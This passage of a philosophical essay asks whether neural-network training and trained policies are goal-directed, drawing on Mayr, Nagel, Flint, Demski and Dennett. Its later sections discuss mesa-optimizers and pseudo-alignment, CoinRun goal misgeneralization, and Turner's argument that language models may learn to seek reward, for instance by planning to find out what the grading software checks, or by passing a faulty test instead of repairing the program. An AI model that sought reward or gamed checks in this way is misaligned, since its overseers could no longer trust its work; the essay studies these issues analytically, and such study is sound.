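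The disagreement matters in practice when something goes wrong. Suppose both figures walk past the food whenever it lies in a dead end. Training adds a standard by which this is a fault in the trained network, because the weights are failing to do what training preserved them for, while in the chance network it is only something the figure does. However, predictions of the next move, or of the effect of changing a certain weight, are the same for both networks. The claim that the policy is teleonomic concerns what directs the behaviour now, so it should hold for both networks or for neither.

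That standard is also easy to apply to random numbers. If an engineer keeps drawing random triples of weights and saves the first one that finds the food, the engineer has selected it for finding the food. Those weights then have a function, although no gradient was involved. A network is a true chance duplicate only if nobody has yet tested and kept it.

### Where the equations coincide

Training and natural selection obey the same equation in at least one case. Suppose a policy chooses between two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1.1 and one that always gives 1.0. It is a softmax policy, so it has one weight for each lever and chooses a lever with probability proportional to e raised to the power of that lever's weight. If the weights are equal, it chooses each lever with probability one half, and the average reward is 1.05. The better lever's advantage, which is its reward minus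 the average, is then 0.05, and the worse lever's is −0.05.

Averaged over the random choices, the policy-gradient rule changes each weight at a rate equal to its action's probability times that action's advantage. The probability appears because the policy learns about an action only when it takes it. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, rather than by how much it changes the weights. For a softmax policy, this cancels the probability factor, so each weight changes at a rate equal to its action's advantage.

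The rest is short. An action's probability is e to the power of its weight, divided by the sum of these terms for all actions. The term on top grows at a relative rate equal to the action's advantage. The sum underneath grows at the average advantage, which is always zero, because the advantages measure distances from the average. Therefore:

rate of change of an action's probability = probability × (its reward − average reward)

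This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of different types in a large population change, with growth rates in place of rewards. If 1,000 bacteria of one strain grow at a rate of 1.1 per hour and 1,000 of another grow at 1.0, after ten hours there are about 59.9 million of the first and 22.0 million of the second, so the first makes up 73.1 per cent of the total. After ten units of training time under natural policy gradient, the policy pulls the better lever with the same probability, 73.1 per cent.

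| Time | Share of the faster strain | Better lever, natural policy gradient | Better lever, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| 20 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 71.7% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 86.5% |

At the start, natural policy gradient raises the better lever's probability by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per unit of time. The plain rule raises it half as fast, and the ratio between their speeds grows when one action is rare. If the better lever had a probability of 1 per cent, natural policy gradient would raise it about fifty times as fast as the plain rule would.

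The average reward under the replicator equation rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, which is 0.05², or 0.0025, at the start. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher is known for a similar theorem about natural selection. Similarly, under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. With fixed growth rates, selection therefore steadily raises the average reward and stops when only the best type is left, much as a bar stops cooling when no temperature difference remains. The average reward may not keep rising if each type's growth rate depends on which others are present. For example, the proportions of three types that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors may cycle indefinitely, as can two networks trained against each other.

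The equation applies to natural selection and to training only under narrow conditions. It only changes the shares of types that already exist, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero, and new variants have to come from another source. In a policy, it requires a separate weight for every action. The maze network doesn't meet this requirement, because a single weight affects moves at many junctions, and an update that makes a good turn more probable at one junction also alters turns at others. The comparison also treats the action probabilities of a single policy as the population, so a 73 per cent share of the bacteria corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of pulling a lever.

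We can learn little about goals from the match in the mathematics, because the equation is the same whether an engineer or a nutrient in a dish set the two rewards. Butlin wouldn't count the learner with the levers as an agent in any case, since its pulls don't change the situation it faces next.

### Which differences matter

Natural selection requires a population, and Mayr came to describe it more as nonrandom elimination than as selection of the best individuals. A training run has only one network and eliminates nothing. It changes that network, as learning changes an animal. This difference matters to anyone who thinks functions require reproduction, but whether a process is teleomatic or teleonomic in Mayr's sense depends on what controls it and how it ends, not on how many individuals take part.

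The way gradient descent searches affects which networks training produces. *Models Don't Get Reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns against taking the selection metaphor too literally, as if training picked at random from all the networks with a very low loss. Gradient descent favours networks that lie in wide valleys of the loss landscape. If two policies earn the same reward, training is less likely to arrive at the one whose slightly less competent version does terribly. Evolution has a similar bias, since every ancestor of a well-adapted animal also had to survive.

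Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, whereas the training software calculates which way to move each weight. But a population can find the same slope by trial. In the toy model with the loss (w − 3)², suppose a weight of 0 has two variants, 0.1 and −0.1. Their losses are 8.41 and 9.61. The difference, −1.2, divided by the distance of 0.2 between the variants gives −6, which is exactly the slope at 0. With a million weights, this method would need two million trials for one update, while software can calculate all the slopes together with a few times the computation needed to run the network once. The calculation saves work but gives no more foresight, so Mayr's remark that selection doesn't plan for the future is equally true of a single gradient step.

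Training differs from natural selection in one way that matters for the two-level reading. Someone writes the loss and the learning-rate schedule into the script before the first update, which is planning for the future in a plain sense. Fitness isn't recorded anywhere in advance, and Mayr says that one can only decide afterwards whether an evolutionary change improved adaptedness. So Mayr's reasons for denying that selection has a goal don't apply to a scripted run as a whole, though they do apply to each of its steps.

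Training is closer to pigeon breeding than to natural selection because people choose the criterion in advance. A breeder decides what a good tail looks like and then chooses which birds to keep, much as an engineer chooses the loss. The nearest counterpart to natural selection in machine learning is probably what happens between runs, when engineers in many places copy the scripts and network designs that worked for others and abandon the rest. Nobody has written a loss function for that process.

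## Other accounts of goal-directedness

Mayr's test of looking for a program puts a scripted training run and a maze-running policy in the same class. But many accounts of goals don't rely on programs, and a defender of the two-level reading could hope that one of them separates training from the trained policy.

### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1979 identified two signs of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is the ability to return to a path toward the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is the ability to find such a path from many starting points. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) points out that a thrown ball lacks persistence, because it does not go back to its old course after a gust of wind. A bacterium swimming toward food has both. It recovers when the water or its own crude steering takes it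 off course, and it can start anywhere in the region where the food is spreading.

Gradient descent also has both. If somebody overwrites the weight in the toy model with 10, the next updates take it to 8.6, 7.48 and 6.584, back toward the valley at 3. But the iron bar has both as well. If somebody heats it with a blowtorch while it is cooling, it still ends up at room temperature.

For a real network, one has to describe the end state of training as a low loss, because a disturbed run will finish with different weights from an undisturbed one. Training also persists toward that end state only until the script stops, so if somebody scrambles the weights 100 updates before then, the script saves a bad network.

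Policies differ in how much disturbance they can handle. For example, two policies might each guide a figure to food in a ten-by-ten maze. One is a lookup table with 10,000 entries, one for each combination of food square and figure square. The other is a planner that searches a map of the maze before every move for the shortest route to the food and takes the first step. Both reach the food from any square, and both recover if somebody moves the figure. If somebody closes a corridor and updates the map, the planner takes another route. The lookup table may keep sending the figure into the closed corridor forever, because its entries were made for the old maze.

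Nagel knew that a ball rolling in a bowl also shows persistence and plasticity, and he did not want to call it goal-directed. He therefore also required a separate regulating mechanism. His favourite example was the governor of an engine, which reduces the supply of steam or fuel when the engine runs too fast. Training has such a mechanism in the code that computes the slopes. An engineer can switch this code off and leave the network intact. The iron bar has no such mechanism, because the temperature difference is both the error and what corrects it.

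Nagel's fuller account thus counts training, the governor and the trained policy as goal-directed, but not the bar. Its weak point is the word "separate", because the governor follows natural law as strictly as the ball does, and wrapping the bar in insulation does, in a way, switch off its cooling.

### Field theory

Persistence and plasticity describe what goal-directed things do, but not how they do it. The field theory behind Babcock and McShea's self-driving car is meant to explain how. Something that strays needs information about the right course wherever it is. Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that this information comes from a field, a larger physical structure that surrounds the thing and acts on it wherever it goes. A sea turtle, for example, can find its home beach from far away because the earth's magnetic field is present all along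 the route.

The theory has three levels: the field at the top, the guided thing in the middle, and the thing's own mechanisms, such as the turtle's brain and muscles, at the bottom. The turtle needs these mechanisms, but Babcock and McShea hold that only the field directs it. Their other main example is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line before other beetles can steal it. Some dung beetles steer by the Milky Way, and they lost their way when experimenters fitted them with small shields that hid the sky.

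A field can be made of anything physical, as long as it surrounds the guided thing, doesn't have that thing as part of its machinery, and acts over its whole extent. Babcock and McShea's hardest case is a herd of caribou moving away from mosquitoes. A mosquito is much smaller than a caribou, but at the summer peak the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic together weigh about 96 million pounds, and they can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single animal. The herd drifts to where there are fewer mosquitoes, so the mosquito population as a whole counts as a field.

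On field theory, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and a ball in a bowl has very little because it is so simple. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, treat a rock falling down a well the same way. They add a scale of agency based on how many levels of guidance a thing has inside it. The rock has almost none, a bacterium has a few, and a beetle has many. They cite Mayr as agreeing that the rock's fall is a kind of teleology. That stretches his view, since he used "teleomatic" and "teleonomic" to name two kinds of process, whereas on field theory the terms mark different degrees of goal-directedness. In *Teleodynamic Learning*, ter Horst and Zambrano (2026) also rank processes on a scale and put raw gradient flow at its lowest, "thermodynamic" stage. The scale is their own proposal, and they tested their learning system only on small data sets.

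Gradient descent is an awkward case for field theory, though this application of the theory is not Babcock and McShea's own. The loss landscape resembles a field in having a slope at every setting of the weights, but it is a function on a space with one dimension per weight, and nothing physical extends through that space. The theory excludes trends that arise from mathematics alone. For instance, variation in a population can't be less than zero, so a population of identical members can only stay the same or become more varied. No field causes this trend, so the theory doesn't count it as goal-directed. If the loss landscape is mathematics in this sense, training is even less goal-directed than the ball in the bowl.

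That verdict seems too quick, because variation cannot fall below zero whatever the physical world is like, whereas a weight moves only because a chip computes a slope and changes a stored charge. It is better to consider a single weight. One weight in a million carries no information about what the network gets wrong. The update supplies that information, and the update depends on the data, the script and all the other weights. McShea and Babcock describe embryos in similar terms. Each cell secretes small amounts of certain substances, which together form gradients across the embryo that direct the cells. A weight fits poorly with the rule that a guided thing must not be part of what produces the field, but an embryo's cells fit it just as poorly.

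On this reading of field theory, a training run is goal-directed, and more so than the ball, because its field is far more complex. The theory also requires a field to stay stable for a long time relative to the movements it guides. A fixed data set and training script meet this condition, but two networks trained against each other may not, because each one's surroundings change as fast as it does.

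The policy raises the same difficulty as training. A robot looking for food in a real building has physical surroundings to guide it, but an agent in a simulated maze has only numbers in a computer's memory. So anyone who rejects the loss landscape as a field should also hesitate to call the maze one.

The claim that only the field directs faces a more serious objection. Sea turtles seem to learn the magnetic signature of their own beach when they hatch, so two turtles from different beaches may meet at the same point in the ocean and swim off in different directions through the same field. The field gives each turtle its position, but their destinations differ because each has stored a different signature. The same is true of the homing network in the corridor, whose target cell is stored in the number c. Babcock and McShea grant that one must know a thing's mechanisms to know whether it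 will respond to a field. In these cases, what is inside the thing also determines its destination, which was Mayr's point about programs.

Michael Levin cut the head and tail off flatworms and altered the electrical state of what remained, and the worms grew a head at each end. They did so again after later cuts, although their genes hadn't changed. A program in the genes can't account for the difference between these worms and normal ones. Mayr could reply that the altered electrical pattern is a somatic program, like the one for the turkey gobbler's display.

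### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, arrived at a similar idea from computing. In *The ground of optimization*, he defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Examples include a ball in a valley, a tree, and a team of builders together with their materials.

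One of Flint's examples is a short gradient descent program that finds the square root of 2 by reducing (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1 with a step size of 0.001. The slope at 1 is −4, so the first update gives 1.004. If somebody overwrites x with 5 while the program is running, the next value is 4.54, and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

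Not every starting number works, although Flint suggests that any will. Overwriting x with −1 leads the program to the negative square root of 2, −1.414. Overwriting it with 0 leaves the program stuck, and 30 makes x swing more and more widely. These cases don't undermine the definition, because Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin of attraction is limited.

He measures such systems by robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they survive, and by "retargetability", meaning whether a microscopic change would give them a different target. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but generally no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different valley floor. A tree is in between, because someone would have to edit the genes in all its cells at once.

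The iron bar belongs with the ball, because changing its final temperature would require heating the whole room. Changing one character in the loss can move the training run's end point, so the run belongs with the robot. Flint's measure doesn't mention programs, but it classifies cases in nearly the same way as the test of copying and altering a program, and it separates the bar from the training run.

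Policies vary on this measure. The food-follower in the corridor is much easier to redirect than the equivalent table, and redirecting a large network requires first finding the relevant activations. Flint does not count a network that identifies faces in a single pass as an optimizing system, which agrees with the earlier conclusion about classifiers.

The definition also leaves out some programs that find an optimum. A program that solves for the lowest point of a curve by algebra, in one step, has no path along which anyone could disturb it. The definition also lets in many uninteresting cases. *Defining optimization* accepts that simple systems which settle into one state are optimizers, and looks for the interesting ones among agents.

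### Selection, control and bottle caps

The alignment researcher Daniel Filan used bottle caps as a counterexample to definitions of an optimizer based only on results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, as it was designed to, but it doesn't pursue that end. If it works loose, it doesn't tighten itself.

The lead in a loaded die is like a bottle cap in this sense, because it favours one result but doesn't correct deviations from it. A training run is different because every update responds to the current slope of the loss. Among trained networks, classifiers are the most like bottle caps, since they don't react to their own errors either.

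In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski orders such cases from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. A thermostat senses an error and corrects it. A plant does this in very complicated ways, though no part of it represents the target. A missile may also track its target with a simple model of the world, and a chess program searches through possible moves. Demski thinks something agent-like appears before search does, though he doesn't say exactly where.

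He mainly contrasts two kinds of optimization, selection and control. A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on each, and tries again, and only its final output counts. His examples include neural network training and natural selection. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows one path, every correction affects what it can do next, and the paths it might have taken are only hypothetical.

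Demski's distinction between selection and control comes closer to the two-level reading than anything in Mayr does. Training can go through millions of bad networks and waste only computation, provided the last one is good, whereas a policy in use has to act well on each occasion. The difference seems to be one of kind, and Demski says it feels to him like a difference of type. But it doesn't make training purposeless, because selection and control are both ways of optimizing.

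The distinction between selection and control is also not sharp. A training run changes a single network instead of choosing among many, and Demski regards this kind of local search as a controller working inside a selection process. Training is more like control when a company keeps training a network while customers use it, because every intermediate version then matters. Conversely, the maze planner is a controller with a selection process inside it, because it compares routes on its map before the figure takes one. Demski ends by wondering whether the two terms classify things or only ways of analysing them, and says he is probably still confused about it.

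### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physical make-up, or from what it was designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and well. He held that the success of the predictions is an objective fact, though nobody notices the pattern in the behaviour without taking the stance.

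If we treat the iron bar as wanting to be as warm as the room, we correctly predict that it will approach room temperature. But the law of cooling gives a more precise prediction with no more effort, so the intentional stance adds nothing.

The stance does add something for a training run. Suppose the script gives a reward whenever the figure steps onto the food, and the food stays in place. An engineer who asks how an agent greedy for reward would behave can foresee, without calculating any gradients, that the figure may learn to step on and off the food all day. But the stance would mislead her about other things. An agent that wanted a low loss and knew of a deeper valley beyond the next hill would cross the hill, whereas plain gradient descent with small steps stays in the valley it is in.

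The stance works for the lookup table only until somebody closes the corridor, but it still works for the planner afterwards. The difference is how many situations the predictions cover. How the system stores its moves matters only to the extent that it affects this range.

### Peirce's continuum

According to Hulswit, Peirce held that every process in nature is directed toward an end to some degree. Peirce compared the final cause, a general type of result, to a court, and the blind push of one event on the next to its sheriff. The court is helpless without the sheriff, and a push that followed no law would be chaos. Gradient descent fits this picture fairly well, with the loss as the court and each update as the sheriff.

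In mechanical behaviour, as Peirce described it, the end state depends entirely on the initial state, there is only one way to reach the end state, and anyone who knows the end state and the laws can work out the initial state. But he thought that no real process is purely mechanical, since every event contains a little chance. In his view, a process that we call mechanical has a negligible degree of finality. He rejected on principle any division of nature into two kinds of process, because he thought that such a view left the division itself unexplained.

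In the model with its valley at 20, the weight is 369.9 after three updates. Dividing its distance from 20 by 0.9 three times gives the original distance of 480, to within rounding. The starting point of 500 can therefore be recovered, so this stretch is mechanical by Peirce's marks. After about 200 updates in 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding has destroyed nearly all trace of the starting point, much as an iron bar left in a room for a day loses nearly all trace of its earlier temperature.

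Hulswit illustrates finality with a tram, which must follow its tracks, and a bus, which can take different streets to its terminus. Training on random batches resembles the bus, because different batches lead to a low loss by different routes. The planner resembles the bus even more closely, because it changes its route when a street is closed. A strict reader of Peirce could object that a computer with a fixed random seed is very much like the tram. This objection would lower the rating of both the training run and the policy.

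### A difference of kind or of degree?

The table applies each account to the bar, a training run and the two maze policies. Flint discusses gradient descent, and Demski discusses the training of networks. The other entries under "Training run", and most of those for the policies, apply the accounts to cases that the accounts' authors may never have considered. The row for Mayr is for comparison.

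| Account | Cooling bar | Training run | Policy that is a lookup table | Policy that plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayr's 1974 definition | Teleomatic | Teleonomic | Teleonomic | Teleonomic |
| Persistence and plasticity | Has both | Has both, until the updates stop | Has both, while the walls stay put | Has both, even if the walls move |
| Nagel, with a separate mechanism | Not goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
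| Field theory | Minimal degree | Higher degree, if the machine's state counts as a field | Goal-directed, if its surroundings are physical | The same, with more going on inside |
| Flint | Optimizing, hard to retarget | Optimizing, easy to retarget | Optimizing, laborious to retarget | Optimizing, easy to retarget |
| Demski | Neither selection nor control | Selection | Control | Control, with selection inside |
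| Dennett | The stance adds nothing | The stance helps with broad tendencies | The stance works in familiar conditions | The stance works in new conditions too |
| Peirce | Slight finality | More finality | More finality | Most finality |

The two-level reading needs an account that gives the training run and the bar one verdict and the two policies another, and no row does this. Accounts that draw a sharp line, such as Nagel's, separate the bar from everything else. Accounts that deal in degrees put the bar last but differ on the order of the others. On some measures training is more goal-directed than the table policy, because a training run can recover from a disturbance to any of a million weights, whereas the table policy fails as soon as somebody closes a door.

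Demski's contrast is the only one that separates training from both policies, and it depends on whether the intermediate attempts count. It would group a pigeon breeder's work with training, although the breeder plainly has a goal.

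## Base objectives and learned objectives

Researchers in AI alignment already have a pair of terms for training and its product, and according to the matching claim, Mayr's terms mark the same division. The pair comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because good results alone aren't enough. Learning algorithms qualify because they search for good weights, and planning algorithms because they search for good plans.

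The base optimizer is the learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent. It selects networks according to the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected reward. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The network selects among its own possible outputs according to its learned objective, or mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the learned objective is whatever happened to give good results in training.

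Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the objective a system appears to pursue. In principle, one could find it by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the system's actions. Under this definition, even a brick has a behavioural objective, but only the trivial one of doing what it does.

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its learned objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose a network earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the network that seeks red things will competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

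### An objective at both levels

Hubinger and colleagues describe both training and the mesa-optimizer as searching and having an objective. On the two-level reading, only the policy has a goal, while training has just an end point. The matching claim therefore pairs "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer", which both imply an objective, with "teleomatic" and "teleonomic", where only "teleonomic" does.

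Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to represent its objective explicitly. Without this requirement, the word "objective" might mean very little, because engineers call any formula that a calculation minimises an objective function. In that loose sense the cooling bar has one too, because its temperature follows the slope of ½(w − 20)². A scripted training run meets the requirement because one line of the script gives the loss, but a single update doesn't because it uses only a slope. The definition thus separates the run from the bar, and it classifies training much as Mayr's definition of a program does.

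The matching claim fits evolution better than training. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer that selects organisms by their genetic fitness, and human brains as mesa-optimizers whose objectives differ from fitness, as when people choose not to have children. But nothing in evolution represents fitness the way a training script represents a loss, so evolution isn't an optimizer by their own definition. They concede that the comparison is only an "evocative analogy" and would not survive close scrutiny.

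### Programs that don't search

The two vocabularies also classify trained networks differently, because a learned objective requires a search and a program in Mayr's sense doesn't. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules, so training doesn't need to produce a network that searches. A tabular model, which learns the right output for every input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer. Most organisms aren't mesa-optimizers either. A plant only carries out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand, yet Mayr would call its growth teleonomic.

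| | The network searches (mesa-optimizer) | The network doesn't search |
|---|---|---|
| **Its behaviour is teleonomic** | A maze network that has learned to compare routes before each move | A learned table with a move for each of the corridor's 81 situations |
| **Its behaviour isn't teleonomic** | A network that searches for the line that best fits a few points, outputs one number and stops | A maze network with random weights |

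The corridor table refutes the matching claim in its simple form. It brings the figure back to the food after every shove, but it has no learned objective because it never compares moves. The network that fits a line is a less certain example. Like an image classifier, it gives a single answer and has no course of behavior to disrupt, but the fitting itself could also be counted as a small process with an end.

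Mayr's ends are a narrower class than behavioural objectives and a wider one than learned objectives, so neither term from the alignment literature can replace his. The corridor table has an end and a behavioural objective but no learned objective. The brick has a behavioural objective but no program, and so no end in Mayr's sense.

How often training produces a searching network depends partly on how varied the task is. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model, which measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend. The environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) of its bits on building a network that supplies x bits of search in any situation it meets. The remaining bits go into ready-made habits, which have to cover all N kinds, so each situation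 gets:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 100 and that x bits of search take x² bits to build, a formula chosen only for illustration. With two kinds of maze, the best value of x is 1, and each maze gets 50.5 bits, hardly more than the 50 it would get from habits alone. With twenty kinds, the best value is 10, which uses all 100 bits and gives each maze 10 bits instead of the 5 it would get from habits alone.

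Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications. The most important is the assumption that different kinds of situation have nothing in common, because a habit such as "don't walk back into a dead end" helps in every maze. The more habits carry over, the weaker the case for search. So a network that does well in a varied environment may still belong with the corridor table, and detours and other signs of planning in its behaviour don't settle whether it searches.

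### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target is probably the idea in AI alignment closest to the claim that training is teleomatic. The argument starts from the policy-gradient rule, in which reward only multiplies an update. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant that the agent is after, and he proposes "cognition-updater" as a more neutral name.

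Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press makes the robot's preceding moves more probable in similar situations. While the robot is working, its network processes images of rubbish, the bin and its own arm, so the updates strengthen its responses to those things and not to the button. Even if the robot later comes to represent the button's effect on its weights, it has no history of acting to cause that effect. Turner adds that a robot that wants clean floors would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might turn the robot into one that no longer cleans.

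Certain reinforcement learning algorithms have been proved to settle on the policy with the most reward, under some conditions. Turner replies that these conditions don't hold in practice, because real agents don't try everything. If the robot has a 1 in 10 million chance of pressing the button itself in any one attempt, and training lasts a million attempts, the chance that it ever does is just under 10 per cent. If it never does, the software has no press to reinforce.

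Training that selects for reward need not produce reward-seekers. As Turner points out, it selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If the robot earns a reward exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, training selects just as strongly for getting rubbish into the bin. If the bin is also the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for getting rubbish into red objects. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness.

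If Turner is right, a policy doesn't simply inherit its goal from the quantity that training increases. The two-level reading depends on this, because it gives the policy a goal that training lacks. But Turner's argument is about what the policy pursues, not what controls training, so it doesn't show that training is teleomatic. He says reward is best understood as a reinforcement schedule, and a schedule that someone writes beforehand and that determines the resulting weights is a good example of prearranged information.

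A commenter in a forum discussion of *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* replies that some systems do maximise reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, does so by definition. So do programs that search a tree of possible moves. Systems like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, use learned heuristics to guide such a search, and training improves the heuristics by making them imitate the search's results. Turner accepted that AIXI maximises reward in theory, but he wouldn't say that this means anyone has produced such an architecture. The AlphaGo example is stronger because people have built such systems. But engineers wrote the search and its target by hand, so the search doesn't have a learned objective, and the example can't support the matching claim.

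Turner's argument also assumed that the network starts with no ideas about reward. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Such a model can produce thoughts about its reward from the first rewarded task onwards, and he now thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, may well strengthen them. If one attempt in a thousand begins with a plan to find out what the grading software checks, a million attempts contain a thousand such plans, and the updates make the successful ones more probable. This is the mechanism Turner described, but here it would produce a model that seeks reward. He says that the question has to be settled by experiment.

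Turner defines a reward-seeker as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, which suggests how such an experiment could work. An engineer could give a coding agent a faulty test that rejects every correct repair, so that the agent has to choose between repairing the program and passing the test. The instructions could not tell the agent to make the test pass, because an agent that did so would only be following instructions. An agent can meet Turner's definition without performing a search or explicitly representing reward, so a reward-seeker might not have a learned objective in Hubinger's sense.

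A model that came to seek reward would be awkward for the two-level reading, because the same formula in the script would be both the criterion of the training run and the goal of the policy's behaviour. It would be strange to call the formula a goal when the policy pursues it but only an end point when the training run reaches it.

### The coin at the end of the level

The corridor's homing network, which ignores the food and heads for cell 7, was an invented example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got much the same result from real training. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin always lay at the right-hand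 end, next to a wall. Reaching it ended the attempt and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

They then moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level, without training the agent further. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the size of the failure has to be judged against a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a simple policy that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. With so many levels, the gap isn't due to chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was partly pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent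 had merely learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in plain view behind it. The results call for some caution because the paper promotes their own company's remedy, but the figures agree with the original finding.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in only 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the result, and more randomness helped further. If a policy that ignores the coin gets it by accident about 55 per cent of the time, ignoring it lowers the average reward by 0.02 × 0.45 × 10, or about 0.09 points out of a possible 10. On this rough estimate, a difference of less than 1 per cent in the average reward was enough to change where the policy went. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar effect in an agent that trained with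 the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and learned to get coins from any part of it.

The trained system consisted of a policy and a critic, a network whose estimates of future reward help train the policy. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the policy walked through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic's estimates therefore suggest the objective "reach the wall", while the policy's behavior suggests "move right", and neither objective involves the coin. Langosco and colleagues add that the experiment doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without searching for anything.

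They checked whether such behaviour counts as goal-directed and found that, by their measure, reliably heading for the goal's old position is as goal-directed as finding the goal wherever it is. They made up paths for several kinds of policy on a 20 by 20 grid and estimated the probability that each path came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than a device that maps observations to moves. The probability was 0.9999 for both of these kinds of path, but 0.07 for paths from a policy that followed one route and moved at random everywhere else.

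### By whose standard did the agent err?

The coin agent's program led it to the right-hand end of the level, and the agent got there. Mayr's definition requires nothing more, so by that definition the agent made no mistake.

By the reward formula it did, since the formula gives 10 for the coin and nothing for the end of the level. But no training level separated the two. If the engineers had written a formula that rewarded reaching the right-hand end, the rewards and the updates would have been the same. The history of the weights doesn't settle the question either. If the weights' function is whatever training preserved them for, then "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" describe it equally well.

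The standard must therefore come from people. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, says that the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". This wording seems to favour the coin, although it also mentions the end of the level. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They call this misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". They need this condition because nothing in the training determined whether colour or shape defined the goal.

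The phrase "base objective" tends to hide the difference between the formula in the script and what the engineers intended by it. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the formula match the intention "outer alignment" and the problem of making the learned objective match the formula "inner alignment." In the coin experiment, the formula matched the intention, but the training levels didn't show which of two goals the formula stood for.

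This result fits the view that training is teleomatic, because the updates favoured the coin no more than the end of the level. But someone who holds that view can't also call the policy pseudo-aligned on the basis of training alone. A learned objective can be pseudo-aligned only if there is a base objective it differs from, and training that consists only of updates doesn't supply one. The base objective would have to come from the training script or the engineers' intentions.

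### Gradient descent inside the network

A language model shown four headlines with their topics, then a fifth without one, will usually supply a topic. It has learned from the examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. One explanation is that the network performs gradient descent on the examples during its forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces an answer.

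Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could do this. Its attention layers compare each item in the text with others and add up information from them, weighted by how well they match.

Suppose the text pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the task is to predict the number paired with 3. Ordinary gradient descent might fit the model "answer = w × input", starting from w = 0, with half the squared error as the loss. The average slope over the two examples is −5, so with a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves w to 0.5, and the model's answer for 3 is 1.5.

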